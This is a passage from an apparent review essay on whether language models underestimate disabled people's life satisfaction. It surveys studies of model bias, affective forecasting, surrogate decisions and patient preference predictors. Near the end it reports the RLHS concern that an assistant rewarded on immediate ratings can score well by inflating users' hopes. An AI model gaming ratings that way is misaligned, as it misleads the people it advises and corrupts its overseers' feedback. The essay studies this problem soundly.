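Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They showed 2,907 Americans pairs of short life stories, each covering a person's work, family, income, hobbies and death, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" GPT-5.4 chose from the same pairs, both with and without reasoning first. The researchers collected its choices before they published any survey results, so it could not have learned the answers from their work.

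Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about two thirds of the time. But people are inconsistent, and when they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their own choice only 74% of the time. GPT-5.4's higher agreement therefore does not mean that it understands people better than they understand each other.

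To allow for this, the researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 picked the story that most people really preferred:

1. From the repeated choices, they worked out that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time.
2. With that noise removed, an average of 80% of people prefer one story in a pair and 20% prefer the other.
3. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would then have a correlation of 0.38 or 0.39 with individual people's choices.
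4. GPT-5.4 reached 0.33 without reasoning and 0.36 with it, which implies that it picked the majority's favourite in about 86% and 92% of pairs.

Both percentages have a standard error of about 12 points, so GPT-5.4 may have followed the majority every time, or noticeably less often than estimated.

The researchers also varied some details at random to measure how much each one mattered. In a quarter of the pairs, one story said the person had been in good health until their final illness. This statement influenced GPT-5.4's choices 4.7 times as much as people's when the model answered directly, and 3.6 times as much when it reasoned. GPT-5.4 is more consistent than people, which makes most details look more influential. Measuring the weight on health relative to the weight on income removes that effect, but the ratios are still about 3.7 and 4.0.

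The human figure is too imprecise to show whether GPT-5.4 has the exaggerated concern with health that Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in older models, though the result looks similar. If people's weight on the sentence is set at 1, its 95% margin of error runs from about −1.7 to 3.7, so people may have ignored the sentence or cared about it nearly as much as GPT-5.4 did. Abdel Haq and colleagues themselves call the comparison uninformative. Also, a story without the sentence did not mention the person's health, so it did not describe a disabled person.

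### Why a good match can be bad news

Abdel Haq and colleagues count it as a success when GPT-5.4 makes the same choice as the public. That is reasonable for income or length of life, since most people have some idea of what more money or more years would mean to them. Disability is different because most people have to imagine it. Suppose one story in a pair is about a woman who breaks her neck at 30, goes back to work as a teacher and dies at 80, and the other is about an uninjured teacher who dies at 70. Most people choosing between them have never lived with a spinal cord injury, and the emergency staff who imagined one were far too pessimistic about life with it.

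If most people turn down the longer life because they expect it to be miserable, a model that also turns it down gets the top score for matching them, though it would have copied their forecast along with their preference. The test cannot separate the forecast from the preference, because either can lead to the same choice. Research on colostomy patients suggests that someone could also turn down the longer life while correctly expecting to be content with it.

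A score of 92% on such a test is a good result for a researcher who wants to know what the public would choose. It is less useful for an assistant advising someone who already has a spinal cord injury, because the public's choices are a poor guide to what life with the injury is like. Abdel Haq and colleagues accept that they cannot yet tell whether the model has recovered people's preferences or copied "systematic biases that masquerade as preferences". They suggest testing models on decisions where researchers already know how people go wrong. Forecasts of life on dialysis would suit this, since Riis and colleagues recorded both what healthy people expected and what patients felt.

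Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about matters such as work, money and risk. Neither addition meaningfully improved its predictions of the respondents' choices. The researchers did not test adding a disability, but the result is a reason to doubt that a line about one in a user's profile would be enough to shift a model's judgments away from what most people think.

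### Questionnaires and social media posts

Bombieri and Rospocher (2025), in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, asked four models to fill in a questionnaire as a person living in the United States. Each model did this 200 times with no further description and 200 times as "a person with a disability". The last of the 13 questions was how satisfied the person was with their life, from 0 to 10.

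When asked to answer as an unspecified person, the models gave average ratings from 7.4 to 8.06, well above the 5.96 that Americans gave in the survey the question came from. Every model gave a lower average when answering as a disabled person. Gemma 3's average fell the most, from 7.4 to 4.3.

This test comes closest to asking models directly how satisfied disabled people are, but it has no ratings by disabled people to compare with the models' answers. The lower scores are not necessarily mistakes, because disabled people do rate their lives somewhat lower on average. Gemma's drop of 3.1 points, from 7.4 for everyone else to 4.3 for disabled people, looks too large to be accurate, but the error could be in either score. If disabled Americans do average 4.3 on this question, Gemma's mistake was to rate everyone else at 7.4.

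The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before reaching the last question, a model had usually described a disabled person who was older and less educated than the unspecified person, worked fewer hours, earned much less and was often divorced. A low rating would fit that description even without a disability. Some of these differences are real, but others are stereotypes. For example, the models nearly always made the disabled person a woman, although about half of disabled Americans are men. The 200 questionnaires also can't be treated as 200 separate people, because Gemma produced only seven different sets of answers when it answered as an unspecified person.

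The social media posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected seem to show the opposite, since models writing as disabled people were far more positive than disabled Reddit users. Real people used "pain", "job", "doctor" and "money" far more often, while the models more often used "community", "journey" and "inclusion". An automatic classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in nearly half of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the model was writing as someone with depression.

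The comparison with Reddit can show that the models write differently from disabled people on those forums, but not that they overestimate how satisfied disabled people are. Many of the Reddit posts came from a forum about depression, and their writers were often asking for help or advice. The researchers asked the models to introduce themselves on social media, where most people try to sound friendly. Bombieri and colleagues also did not collect posts by nondisabled Reddit users, who might have sounded nearly as unhappy when they wrote about their own problems.

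They also compared posts that models wrote as disabled people with posts the same models wrote as people in general. The disabled characters talked more about struggle, pride and advocacy, and less about careers, food and sunsets. This comparison holds the task nearly constant, so it is better evidence that mentioning a disability changes what a model writes. But both kinds of post were relentlessly cheerful, and the comparison cannot show which is closer to real life.

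Both studies tested GPT-4o mini. In one, it rated a disabled person's life lower than other people's on a questionnaire. In the other, it wrote cheerful posts in a disabled person's name. The two results are compatible, because people are expected to be polite when they introduce themselves to strangers, while the questionnaire only required a numerical rating. An assistant could similarly congratulate the woman on her job offer and then steer her away from the job. A test that measured only the tone of the reply might well miss this.

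### Stories, job candidates and everyday advice

Researchers at Special Olympics International and Oregon State University had five leading models, including ChatGPT and Claude, write about 25,000 stories about people in everyday situations, such as crossing a street or going to a shop. Half of the stories were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* reports that characters with intellectual disabilities were more supervised, were less independent and had less say in decisions. They also tended to be younger, even when the prompt gave no age, and the stories more often treated them as an inspiration to others.

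Some people with intellectual disabilities have a lot of supervision, so a difference between the two halves is not automatically an error. Making adults younger is harder to defend. A separate AI model did the scoring, and its scores may also reflect stereotypes. The finding about independence matters for welfare because feeling free is closely connected with life satisfaction in the World Values Survey, and a model that assumes a person has little say in their life might never check whether they want more.

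In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. Most candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and the researchers also varied the candidates' gender, nationality and caste. They checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm, such as treating the candidate as helpless, valuing them only for diversity targets, or crediting them with extraordinary powers. At least one appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity.

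The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The 43.3% comes from only 60 conversations, and five of the eight harms concern attitudes to disability, so fewer of them can occur in a conversation that never mentions a disability. A single remark about assistive technology could be enough for a conversation to count as harmful. The researchers also didn't measure which candidates got the job. But the remarks are informative because some underestimate candidates and others expect too much of them. One manager asks of a blind teacher, "how will she manage a classroom", while another expects an autistic developer to write "bug-free code". Neither manager has learned anything about the candidate. Several widely used filters for toxic language flagged none of the conversations.

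In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested the advice that language models give. They wrote 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support children's education at home, and nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability, for example "children with vision impairments". They put all the questions to 21 models and scored the answers for tone, quality and how favourably they portrayed people.

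Depending on the model, the version with a disability got an answer with a noticeably more negative tone in 50% to 62% of cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because somewhat under half of the answers would come out worse even if tone varied at random from one answer to the next, and a word like "impairment" can lower a score by itself. The factual errors are more worrying. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggested text-to-speech software for people with hearing impairments, which turns words they can read into sound they may not hear. Larger models made fewer factual errors but were not reliably better on tone or stereotypes.

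The questions about disability were also harder because they required specialist knowledge. Sending the job-offer message with and without the mention of a wheelchair would avoid this problem, because a model needs no extra knowledge to answer it.

### Models that miss as people miss

None of these audits compares a model's errors with the errors that people make at the same task. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for a different kind of prediction in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* They used records from four studies of digital programmes for quitting smoking or improving mental wellbeing. In a typical question, they described a smoker who was confident but did not think it very important to prepare for quitting, and asked how much effort that person would put into an activity after getting feedback from a human coach. They then compared the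 answers of five models and a group of human raters with what users of the programmes had reported.

The best models did about as well as the human raters, but neither did very well. Estimates based on 40 to 200 real observations of each activity were better than all of theirs. Albers and colleagues think the remaining error comes mainly from the difference between imagining behaviour and carrying it out, rather than from a weakness specific to language models.

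The result from Albers and colleagues fits the idea that models inherit people's mistakes, but they measured only the size of the errors and did not check whether they ran in the same direction. If users' actual effort is 5 out of 10, a rater who predicts 7 and a model that predicts 3 are both wrong by 2, and averaging their answers gives the right number. If both predict 7, the model has probably picked up a common human belief, and averaging doesn't reduce the error. The study also asked about effort and motivation, not about how well anyone's life was going.

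Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, compared more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 doctors and 17 psychologists. They gave the models and the professionals fictional case descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, and asked whether each person needed constant or long-term help because they could not live independently. Polish disability boards use this question in deciding on benefits.

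The models and the doctors were less likely than the psychologists to answer that people needed help with "basic life needs". They mostly interpreted the phrase as survival and physical self-care, whereas the psychologists also counted communication and contact with other people. By the psychologists' standard, the models underestimated how much help people needed. An assistant using the narrower definition might tell an autistic user who can cook and dress that they are managing fine, even if they have nobody to talk to.

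The people in the case descriptions were fictional, so nobody could ask them what help they wanted, and the psychologists may have been wrong. The study still shows that fairly new models can agree with one group of professionals and disagree with another about what a person needs. The models scored higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, 41 against 29 on average, but the scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. An assistant that says it might be wrong about a user's life may be no less likely to be wrong.

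### The missing test

Pataranutaporn and colleagues had models' predictions and people's own ratings, but no predictions by outsiders. Abdel Haq and colleagues had the public's choices, but nothing from people who had lived the lives in the stories. No published test that puts models' predictions, outsiders' predictions and disabled people's reports on one scale has come to light, although one may exist. It would not be especially difficult to run:

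1. Choose several conditions and keep them separate, for example spinal cord injury, deafness, chronic pain and depression.
2. Ask a few hundred people with each condition to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and record how long they have had it. Recruit them from patient registers or national surveys, not from forums.
3. Ask people without the condition to predict the average rating that this group will give.
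4. Put the same question to each model in the same words, and repeat it with several other wordings.
5. Collect the models' answers before publishing the ratings, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did.

If ratings within a group typically vary by 2 points, 400 people are enough to pin down the group's average to within about 0.2. The researchers could then calculate how much of the outsiders' error each model repeats:

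share repeated = (model's prediction − disabled people's average) / (outsiders' prediction − disabled people's average)

A share of 0 means that the model agrees with disabled people, and a share of 1 means that it agrees with outsiders. A negative share means that it errs in the opposite direction from outsiders. The figures in this example are invented:

| Condition | Disabled people's average | Outsiders' prediction | Model's prediction | Model's error | Share repeated |
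|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury | 6.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| Deafness | 7.2 | 5.7 | 7.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Depression | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |

The model repeats most of the outsiders' mistake about spinal cord injury and most of their opposite mistake about depression. These errors mostly cancel, so its average error across the three conditions is only −0.3, and a researcher who grouped the conditions together as "disability" would think the model nearly accurate. The share of the outsiders' error that the model repeats is not informative where outsiders are almost right, because their error, the denominator, is then close to zero.

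A model could do well on this test and still give bad advice. The research on dialysis and spinal cord injury has been public for decades, and a model trained on it may answer correctly when asked about wheelchair users' life satisfaction. But the woman with the job offer doesn't ask about that, so the researchers would also need to send each model both versions of her message and compare its advice and the rating it would predict for her. If a model correctly predicts 6.5 for people with spinal cord injuries but recommends the quieter post only when she mentions the wheelchair, it isn't applying that prediction to its advice.

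### Errors in both directions

Existing tests give some support to the worry that models judge life with poor health or disability too negatively, but several found errors in the other direction. Only Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared predictions of life satisfaction with people's own ratings, so "lower" or "more negative" in the other rows does not always mean "too low".

| Direction | Finding | What the researchers compared it with |
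|---|---|---|
| Too low | Exaggerated penalty for poor health (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | People's own life satisfaction |
| Possibly too low | Weight on good health 3.6 to 4.7 times the human estimate (Abdel Haq and colleagues) | The public's choices, measured imprecisely |
| Lower | Lower life satisfaction in questionnaires answered as a disabled person (Bombieri and Rospocher) | The same models answering as an unspecified person |
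| Lower | Less independence for characters with intellectual disabilities (Disability Scoop) | Stories about people with no stated diagnosis |
| More negative | Worse tone and more factual errors in advice (Panda and colleagues) | Answers to the same questions without a disability |
| Both | Job candidates described as helpless or as having extraordinary powers (Phutane and colleagues) | Candidates with no stated identity |
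| Too high | Too little weight on freedom, which flatters the lives of people who have little of it (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | People's own life satisfaction |
| More positive | Cheerful posts written as disabled people (Bombieri and colleagues) | Disabled Reddit users' posts |
| More positive | Fewer people judged to need constant or long-term help (Wodziński and colleagues) | Psychologists' decisions |
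| Unknown | Errors about as large as human raters' (Albers and colleagues) | Behaviour that users reported |

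## Whether stated preferences contain the same mistake

If a language model underestimates how well disabled people's lives go, acting on what users say may be safer, but only if they know the life they are talking about. A man who injured his spinal cord yesterday has no experience of living with his disability, so he is still an outsider. When he says he will never enjoy anything again, he is making the same kind of prediction as the emergency staff who imagined such an injury, and he may be wrong for the same reasons.

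### How people forecast their own feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that people usually know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react. Wilson and Gilbert call this error the impact bias. In one study, students predicted that living in a good or a bad dormitory would make a large difference to their happiness a year later, but the two groups turned out to be almost equally happy. Academics likewise overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after a university refused them a permanent post.

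The focusing illusion is one cause. Another is that people do not foresee how they will make sense of what happens to them. An unexpected event holds people's attention and provokes strong feelings until they find an explanation, after which it seems more ordinary and the feelings weaken. In one experiment, people who failed to get an attractive job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had rejected them than if a whole team had, because one person's judgement is easier to dismiss. They had not predicted this difference. Wilson and Gilbert call this failure to anticipate one's own psychological defences "immune neglect", by analogy with the body's immune system. These defences work mostly outside awareness, so the newly injured man cannot find out by looking inward how well his will work.

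Wilson and Gilbert also describe errors in the other direction, such as shoppers who have just eaten underestimating how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Someone who has never had severe pain might similarly underestimate how bad years of it would be, so an assistant should not assume that every forecast about a disability is too gloomy.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual way of measuring the impact bias exaggerates it. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel in general, then later ask the same people how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the event. They tested this with students before and after the 2008 US presidential election, and with others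 waiting for an exam grade. Students accurately predicted their feelings about the event itself. They overestimated only when both questions were about their feelings in general, and a clearer question reduced the error.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that their critics had left out many contrary studies and misclassified others, and that correcting these errors removes the support for the critics' claim. The disagreement continues, and *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies find overestimation, some underestimation and some accurate forecasts.

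The criticism matters for how an assistant reads a message. If the injured man writes "I'll still be heartbroken about my legs next year", he may be right and still rate his life at 6. An assistant that took the sentence as a forecast of his life satisfaction would attribute to him a mistake he had not made. It could instead ask what he expects an ordinary day to be like.

### Forecasts by newly disabled people

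*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) used forecasts that largely avoid this problem. From 1991 to 2004, the German panel survey that Lucas had used asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Neither question mentioned disability. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the forecasts people made in their first interview after becoming disabled with ratings five years later. They measured both against each person's ratings from more than three years before the disability began.

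| Life satisfaction | Points below the earlier level |
|---|---|
| First interview after onset | 0.65 |
| Forecast at that interview for five years later | 0.49 |
| Reported five years later | 0.29 |

People expected some recovery but underestimated it by 0.20 points, or 56%. Some may have done better than expected because their health improved, but failure to foresee adaptation is the likelier explanation, since the error was larger, at 0.32 points, among people who remained disabled for at least five years. Newly widowed people made an even larger error, being too pessimistic by 0.63 points.

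The result for disability is less certain than the one for widowhood. It is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and not in every alternative sample the researchers tried. The survey always asked about the present first, so people may have formed their forecast by slightly adjusting the answer they had just given. A gradual change over the five years in how people used the scale could also make accurate forecasts look wrong, and the researchers could not apply their test for this to disability. A single change at the onset of disability would not have this effect, because the forecast and the later rating both came after it.

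Even taken at face value, an error of 0.20 is small compared with outsiders' errors about dialysis or spinal cord injury. The survey counted people as disabled once they had an officially certified 30% loss of earning capacity, which is usually far milder than paralysis. Some had already been disabled for months when interviewed. The error may be small because people stop being outsiders quite quickly, but the mildness of many of the disabilities could explain it just as well.

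### Preferences that change with illness

People use an advance directive to state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Anyone who writes one in good health is judging conditions they have never had. If living with those conditions changes what they want, the directive may no longer match their wishes.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked 5,711 patients in total, at least twice each, about matters such as resuscitation, ventilators, where they wanted to die, and whether they cared more about comfort or a longer life. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their minds at least once. Discussing patients' wishes in advance did not clearly make them more stable. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and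 families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier.

Part of this instability comes from the way the reviewers counted. They counted patients as having changed even if they wavered once and then returned to their original answer, and patients who are asked more often have more chances to waver. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. The reviewers often could not tell which way preferences had changed, so the review does not show that ill people generally come to want more treatment than they had expected.

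A later preference is not always better informed. In one of the studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to put quality of life ahead of length. An assistant that always followed the latest statement would sometimes act on a misunderstanding or temporary hopelessness.

Other research finds more stability. An earlier review, which *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises, found that most patients kept their preferences and about 30% changed them. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* describes 82 frail older people who had recently been acutely ill. Over the next six months, most consistently rated five of six aims, such as comfort and independence, as important. These aims are broad, though, and someone can still value independence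 after changing their mind about whether a ventilator would take it away.

People who are ill can still be outsiders to conditions they haven't experienced, as when a patient with heart failure dreads a feeding tube without having lived with one. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients thought that incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others were as bad as death or worse. Yet people with locked-in syndrome need a great deal of care, and most of those who answered Bruno and colleagues' survey rated their lives at or above the middle of the scale.

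### Three bases for action in two cases

In an invented example, a teacher has used a wheelchair for twenty years, and a man was paralysed in an accident last week. The teacher's life satisfaction is 7.5, and the man's will be 6.0 a year from now. These figures ignore scale recalibration. For each person, an assistant could rely on what the person says, an uncorrected estimate absorbed from outsiders, or an estimate corrected towards what people with the same disability report.

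| Basis for action | Teacher now (actual 7.5) | Error | Injured man in a year (actual 6.0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own word | 7.5 | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Uncorrected estimate | 5.0 | −2.5 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Corrected estimate | 7.0 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The teacher's own account of her life is more accurate than either estimate. The man's account of his is less accurate than both, even the uncorrected estimate, which repeats the outsiders' mistake. An assistant that used the same basis for both people would be off by an average of 1.5 points if it relied on their own accounts, 2.25 if it used uncorrected estimates and 0.5 if it used corrected ones. If it believed the teacher and used the corrected estimate for the man, the average error would fall to 0.25.

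The cases differ because the teacher is describing a life she has lived and the man is describing one he imagines. How long someone has been disabled is only a rough sign of which they are doing. The teacher would also be imagining if she predicted how she would cope with losing her sight, and the man knows best how this week has been. The woman with the job offer draws on both experience and imagination in one message, since she has lived the life she rates at 8 but has never tried a job with monthly travel.

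The man's place in the ranking also depends on the size of his error. If he were too pessimistic by only 0.3, about as much as the Germans who remained disabled, he would predict 5.7 and be more accurate than the corrected estimate. An assistant cannot tell from one message how large his error is, but it has more reason to doubt a forecast made a week after the accident than one made eight months after it.

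Suppose he asks the assistant to write his letter of resignation because he believes he will never enjoy his work again. Drawing on the corrected estimate, the assistant could tell him that people with his injury often rate their lives much higher after a year than he expects to. It could also ask whether his employer would hold the job open, and write the letter if he still wants it. Holding the job open may make it harder for him to accept his decision, because Wilson and Gilbert report that people often accept decisions more readily when they cannot reverse them.

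A better forecast gives the assistant a reason to inform him, but refusing to write the letter would need much more support. The 5.5 is an average for people like him. If their ratings typically vary by 2 points around it, about one in ten will be at 3.0 or below after a year, just as he fears, and the assistant does not know whether he is one of them. He can weigh the figures against what he knows about his pain, his savings and his boss. He may also have reasons to resign that are unrelated to the forecast, such as wanting to be at home with his children.

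### Relatives and doctors

Some patients cannot say what they want, for instance because they are in a coma. A surrogate, usually a relative, then decides with the doctors. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows what that is, the surrogate is usually meant to choose what would be best for the patient.

Because researchers cannot ask a patient in a coma whether a surrogate guessed correctly, they usually ask people who can still answer what they would want in an imagined situation, and separately ask surrogates to predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, nearly all of them about treatment to save or prolong life. Surrogates were right 68% of the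 time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. For scenarios involving dementia or other loss of mental capacity, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%.

These percentages can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes when nearly all patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered treatment for an imagined stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been correct 97.5% of the time. Across the four scenarios, surrogates averaged 76.5%, and their agreement with patients was little or no better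 than chance.

The review of 16 studies found no significant benefit from discussing the patient's wishes beforehand, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites similar results. However, one study in the dementia review found that surrogates were considerably more accurate if they had discussed those wishes with the patient. Many surrogates are not trying to predict the patient's wishes. In another study, 78% gave more weight to the patient's wellbeing than to the patient's preferences. If the patient has a disability, those surrogates may be relying on an outsider's estimate of that wellbeing.

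Doctors' decisions often fail to match patients' wishes too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the treatment orders in medical records matched patients' stated wishes in only 30.2% of cases. Stahl gives the case of Michael Hickson as an example of what can happen when a doctor relies on a judgement of wellbeing. Hickson, who was blind and paralysed and had a brain injury, caught Covid-19 in 2020, and his doctors decided not to put him on a ventilator. His wife recorded a doctor telling her that he did not have much quality of life, and confirming that this referred to his paralysis and brain injury. She thought that his life was good and that he would have wanted treatment. Hickson died, and it is unclear whether a ventilator would have saved him. Stahl argues that his wife was better placed to judge what he valued than a team who had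 not known him before.

An American appeals court ruled that removing Terri Schiavo's feeding tube was not disability discrimination. Her doctors had diagnosed a permanent vegetative state, and her husband had based the decision on what she had wanted, not on his own view of her quality of life. The ruling protects patients from other people's low estimates of their quality of life, but not from low estimates they made themselves when they were healthy.

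### Predicting preferences with AI

Software might predict patients' wishes better than relatives do, and spare relatives some of the strain of guessing. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a tool in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Their "patient preference predictor" would use a survey of many people about imagined medical situations, along with facts such as a patient's age, education and religion, to predict what similar people would choose. Critics objected that a prediction from such facts ignores the patient's own reasons.

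*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed to meet this objection with a language model trained further on one person's emails, health records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. Its example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor based on similar women might predict that she would refuse tube feeding, while one trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it. Nobody had built or tested such a system at the time of the proposal.

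Critics doubted that language models were reliable enough, since the politeness or wording of a question can change the answer. Two of them, Starke and Jox, also doubted that a model could follow a patient's personal reasoning. They later helped build a prototype with somewhat different methods, whose accuracy reached 70.6%. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) consider this promising because it is at least as good as typical results for human surrogates. They also welcome a suggestion to have the model draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it.

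In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Each question offered two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health and cost to the patient. Given a person's answers to 28 questions, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five answers, its accuracy was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

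The 50 "patients" in this test were synthetic. The researchers generated their answers from those of real people with a history of cancer, but no real patient confirmed or rejected GPT-4's predictions. Synthetic patients' answers may also be more regular than those of real patients, and so easier to predict.

Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of such predictors, but surrogates wanted to decide for themselves how to use a prediction. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Some surrogates worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

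### What counts as a correct prediction

Relatives, the prototype and GPT-4 all scored around 70%, but their scores do not measure the same thing.

| Prediction | Result | What researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Newly disabled people's forecasts (Odermatt and Stutzer) | 0.20 points too low | The same people's life satisfaction five years later |
| Relatives' predictions in the 16 studies | 68% correct | Patients' own answers about imagined situations |
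| Treatment orders in medical records | 30.2% agreement | Patients' own stated preferences |
| Starke and colleagues' prototype | Up to 70.6% correct | People's own answers about imagined situations |
| GPT-4's predictions (Cheng and colleagues) | 70.5% correct | Synthetic patients' answers |

Only the German forecasts were compared with how people's lives later went. A predictor that perfectly matches people's answers about imagined situations also repeats every mistake in them. Suppose that 70 of 100 healthy people say they would refuse a ventilator after a high spinal cord injury, but only 15 would refuse it once they had lived with the injury. A program that always predicted "refuse" would be 70% accurate on the first set of answers and 15% accurate on the second. Training it on each person's emails could raise the first score without raising the second, since people write most of their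 emails before the injury.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also warns that a model may predict what someone wanted for a future condition rather than what they would want once in it. It notes that human surrogates have the same limitation. Earp and colleagues see the matter differently because they aim to respect what the patient wanted when last able to decide. On that view, an answer given after recovery may even mislead, since the illness may have changed the person. But a family that wants to know how good the patient's life would be needs answers from people who already live with the condition. An assistant helping them should present the two kinds of evidence separately and explain which question each one answers.

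An AI system should also check whether the patient can still be asked. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that brain scans show about 15% of patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state can follow instructions, such as imagining a game of tennis. In one survey, 82% of healthcare professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. One man whom doctors had presumed unaware for 12 years used the scanner to answer yes-or-no questions. He said he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television.

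## Whether the mistake can be corrected

A developer who finds that an assistant underestimates how good disabled people's lives are could give it the right figures, train it on how its advice turned out, recruit different raters, screen its answers with another model, or have it ask users more questions. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on other problems, such as shopping advice and toxic language, so how well they would correct this mistake is still partly a guess.

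### Supplying the facts

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that language models overestimated life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa. They tried to correct Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it a single finding, that average life satisfaction there "is typically lower than in most other regions". They chose Claude because it had been the most cautious model in their experiment with invented facts. With that finding, Claude predicted ratings for 14,000 people in 14 countries, four of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

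Without the added fact, and after allowing for individual circumstances, Claude rated Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe as high as the United States or higher. With the fact, it rated all four significantly below the United States, as people's own ratings do, and its errors for the region shrank substantially. Its predictions were still too high, perhaps because the added sentence gave the direction of the difference but not its size. Predictions for other countries also changed noticeably, including some in Latin America, where models had been too pessimistic. There were early signs that Claude had also changed how much weight it gave to personal characteristics such as income and health, which the sentence did not mention.

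An equivalent sentence for disability might be "Disabled people are more satisfied with their lives than most people think." It is true of many physical disabilities, but it also gives no figure, and it groups together conditions for which a model may err in opposite directions. Suppose the sentence raised every prediction in the invented example of three conditions by 1.5 points:

| Condition | People's own average | Prediction before | Error before | Prediction after | Error after |
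|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury | 6.5 | 4.5 | −2.0 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Deafness | 7.2 | 7.5 | +0.3 | 9.0 | +1.8 |
| Depression | 4.5 | 5.3 | +0.8 | 6.8 | +2.3 |

The estimate for spinal cord injury becomes much more accurate, but the average size of the error rises from about 1.0 to 1.5. An assistant corrected in this way might reassure a user with depression who needs help, or assume that a user who complains about a broken lift will get used to it.

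Models can already be too flattering about disabled people. In the fictional hiring conversations that Phutane and colleagues scored, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score of five models for treating disabled candidates like children (0.34) but the highest for giving them superhuman qualities (0.76). A developer who checked only whether models treated candidates like children would have thought Claude the best of the five, though the scores don't show that avoiding one stereotype causes the other.

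A more useful fact would state the condition, how long people have had it, their average rating and how much their ratings vary. For example, "People who have had this injury for at least five years average 6.5, and about two thirds of them are between 4.5 and 8.5." The average indicates how far the model should move its estimate, and the range shows that many people are far from that average. The developer would still have to check the model's advice as well as its estimates.

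### Judging advice after the outcome

A rater who scores career advice as soon as it appears has to forecast how the job will go. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the outcome before they score the advice. They worry that forecasts are often wrong and that an assistant can influence those forecasts. An assistant rewarded according to immediate ratings can score well by raising people's hopes.

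Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and bad advice can hurt the people who follow it. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result. They tested this mainly with a shopping assistant:

1. The assistant sees the features and prices of three products. The customer, played by another language model, cannot see the features and has to ask.
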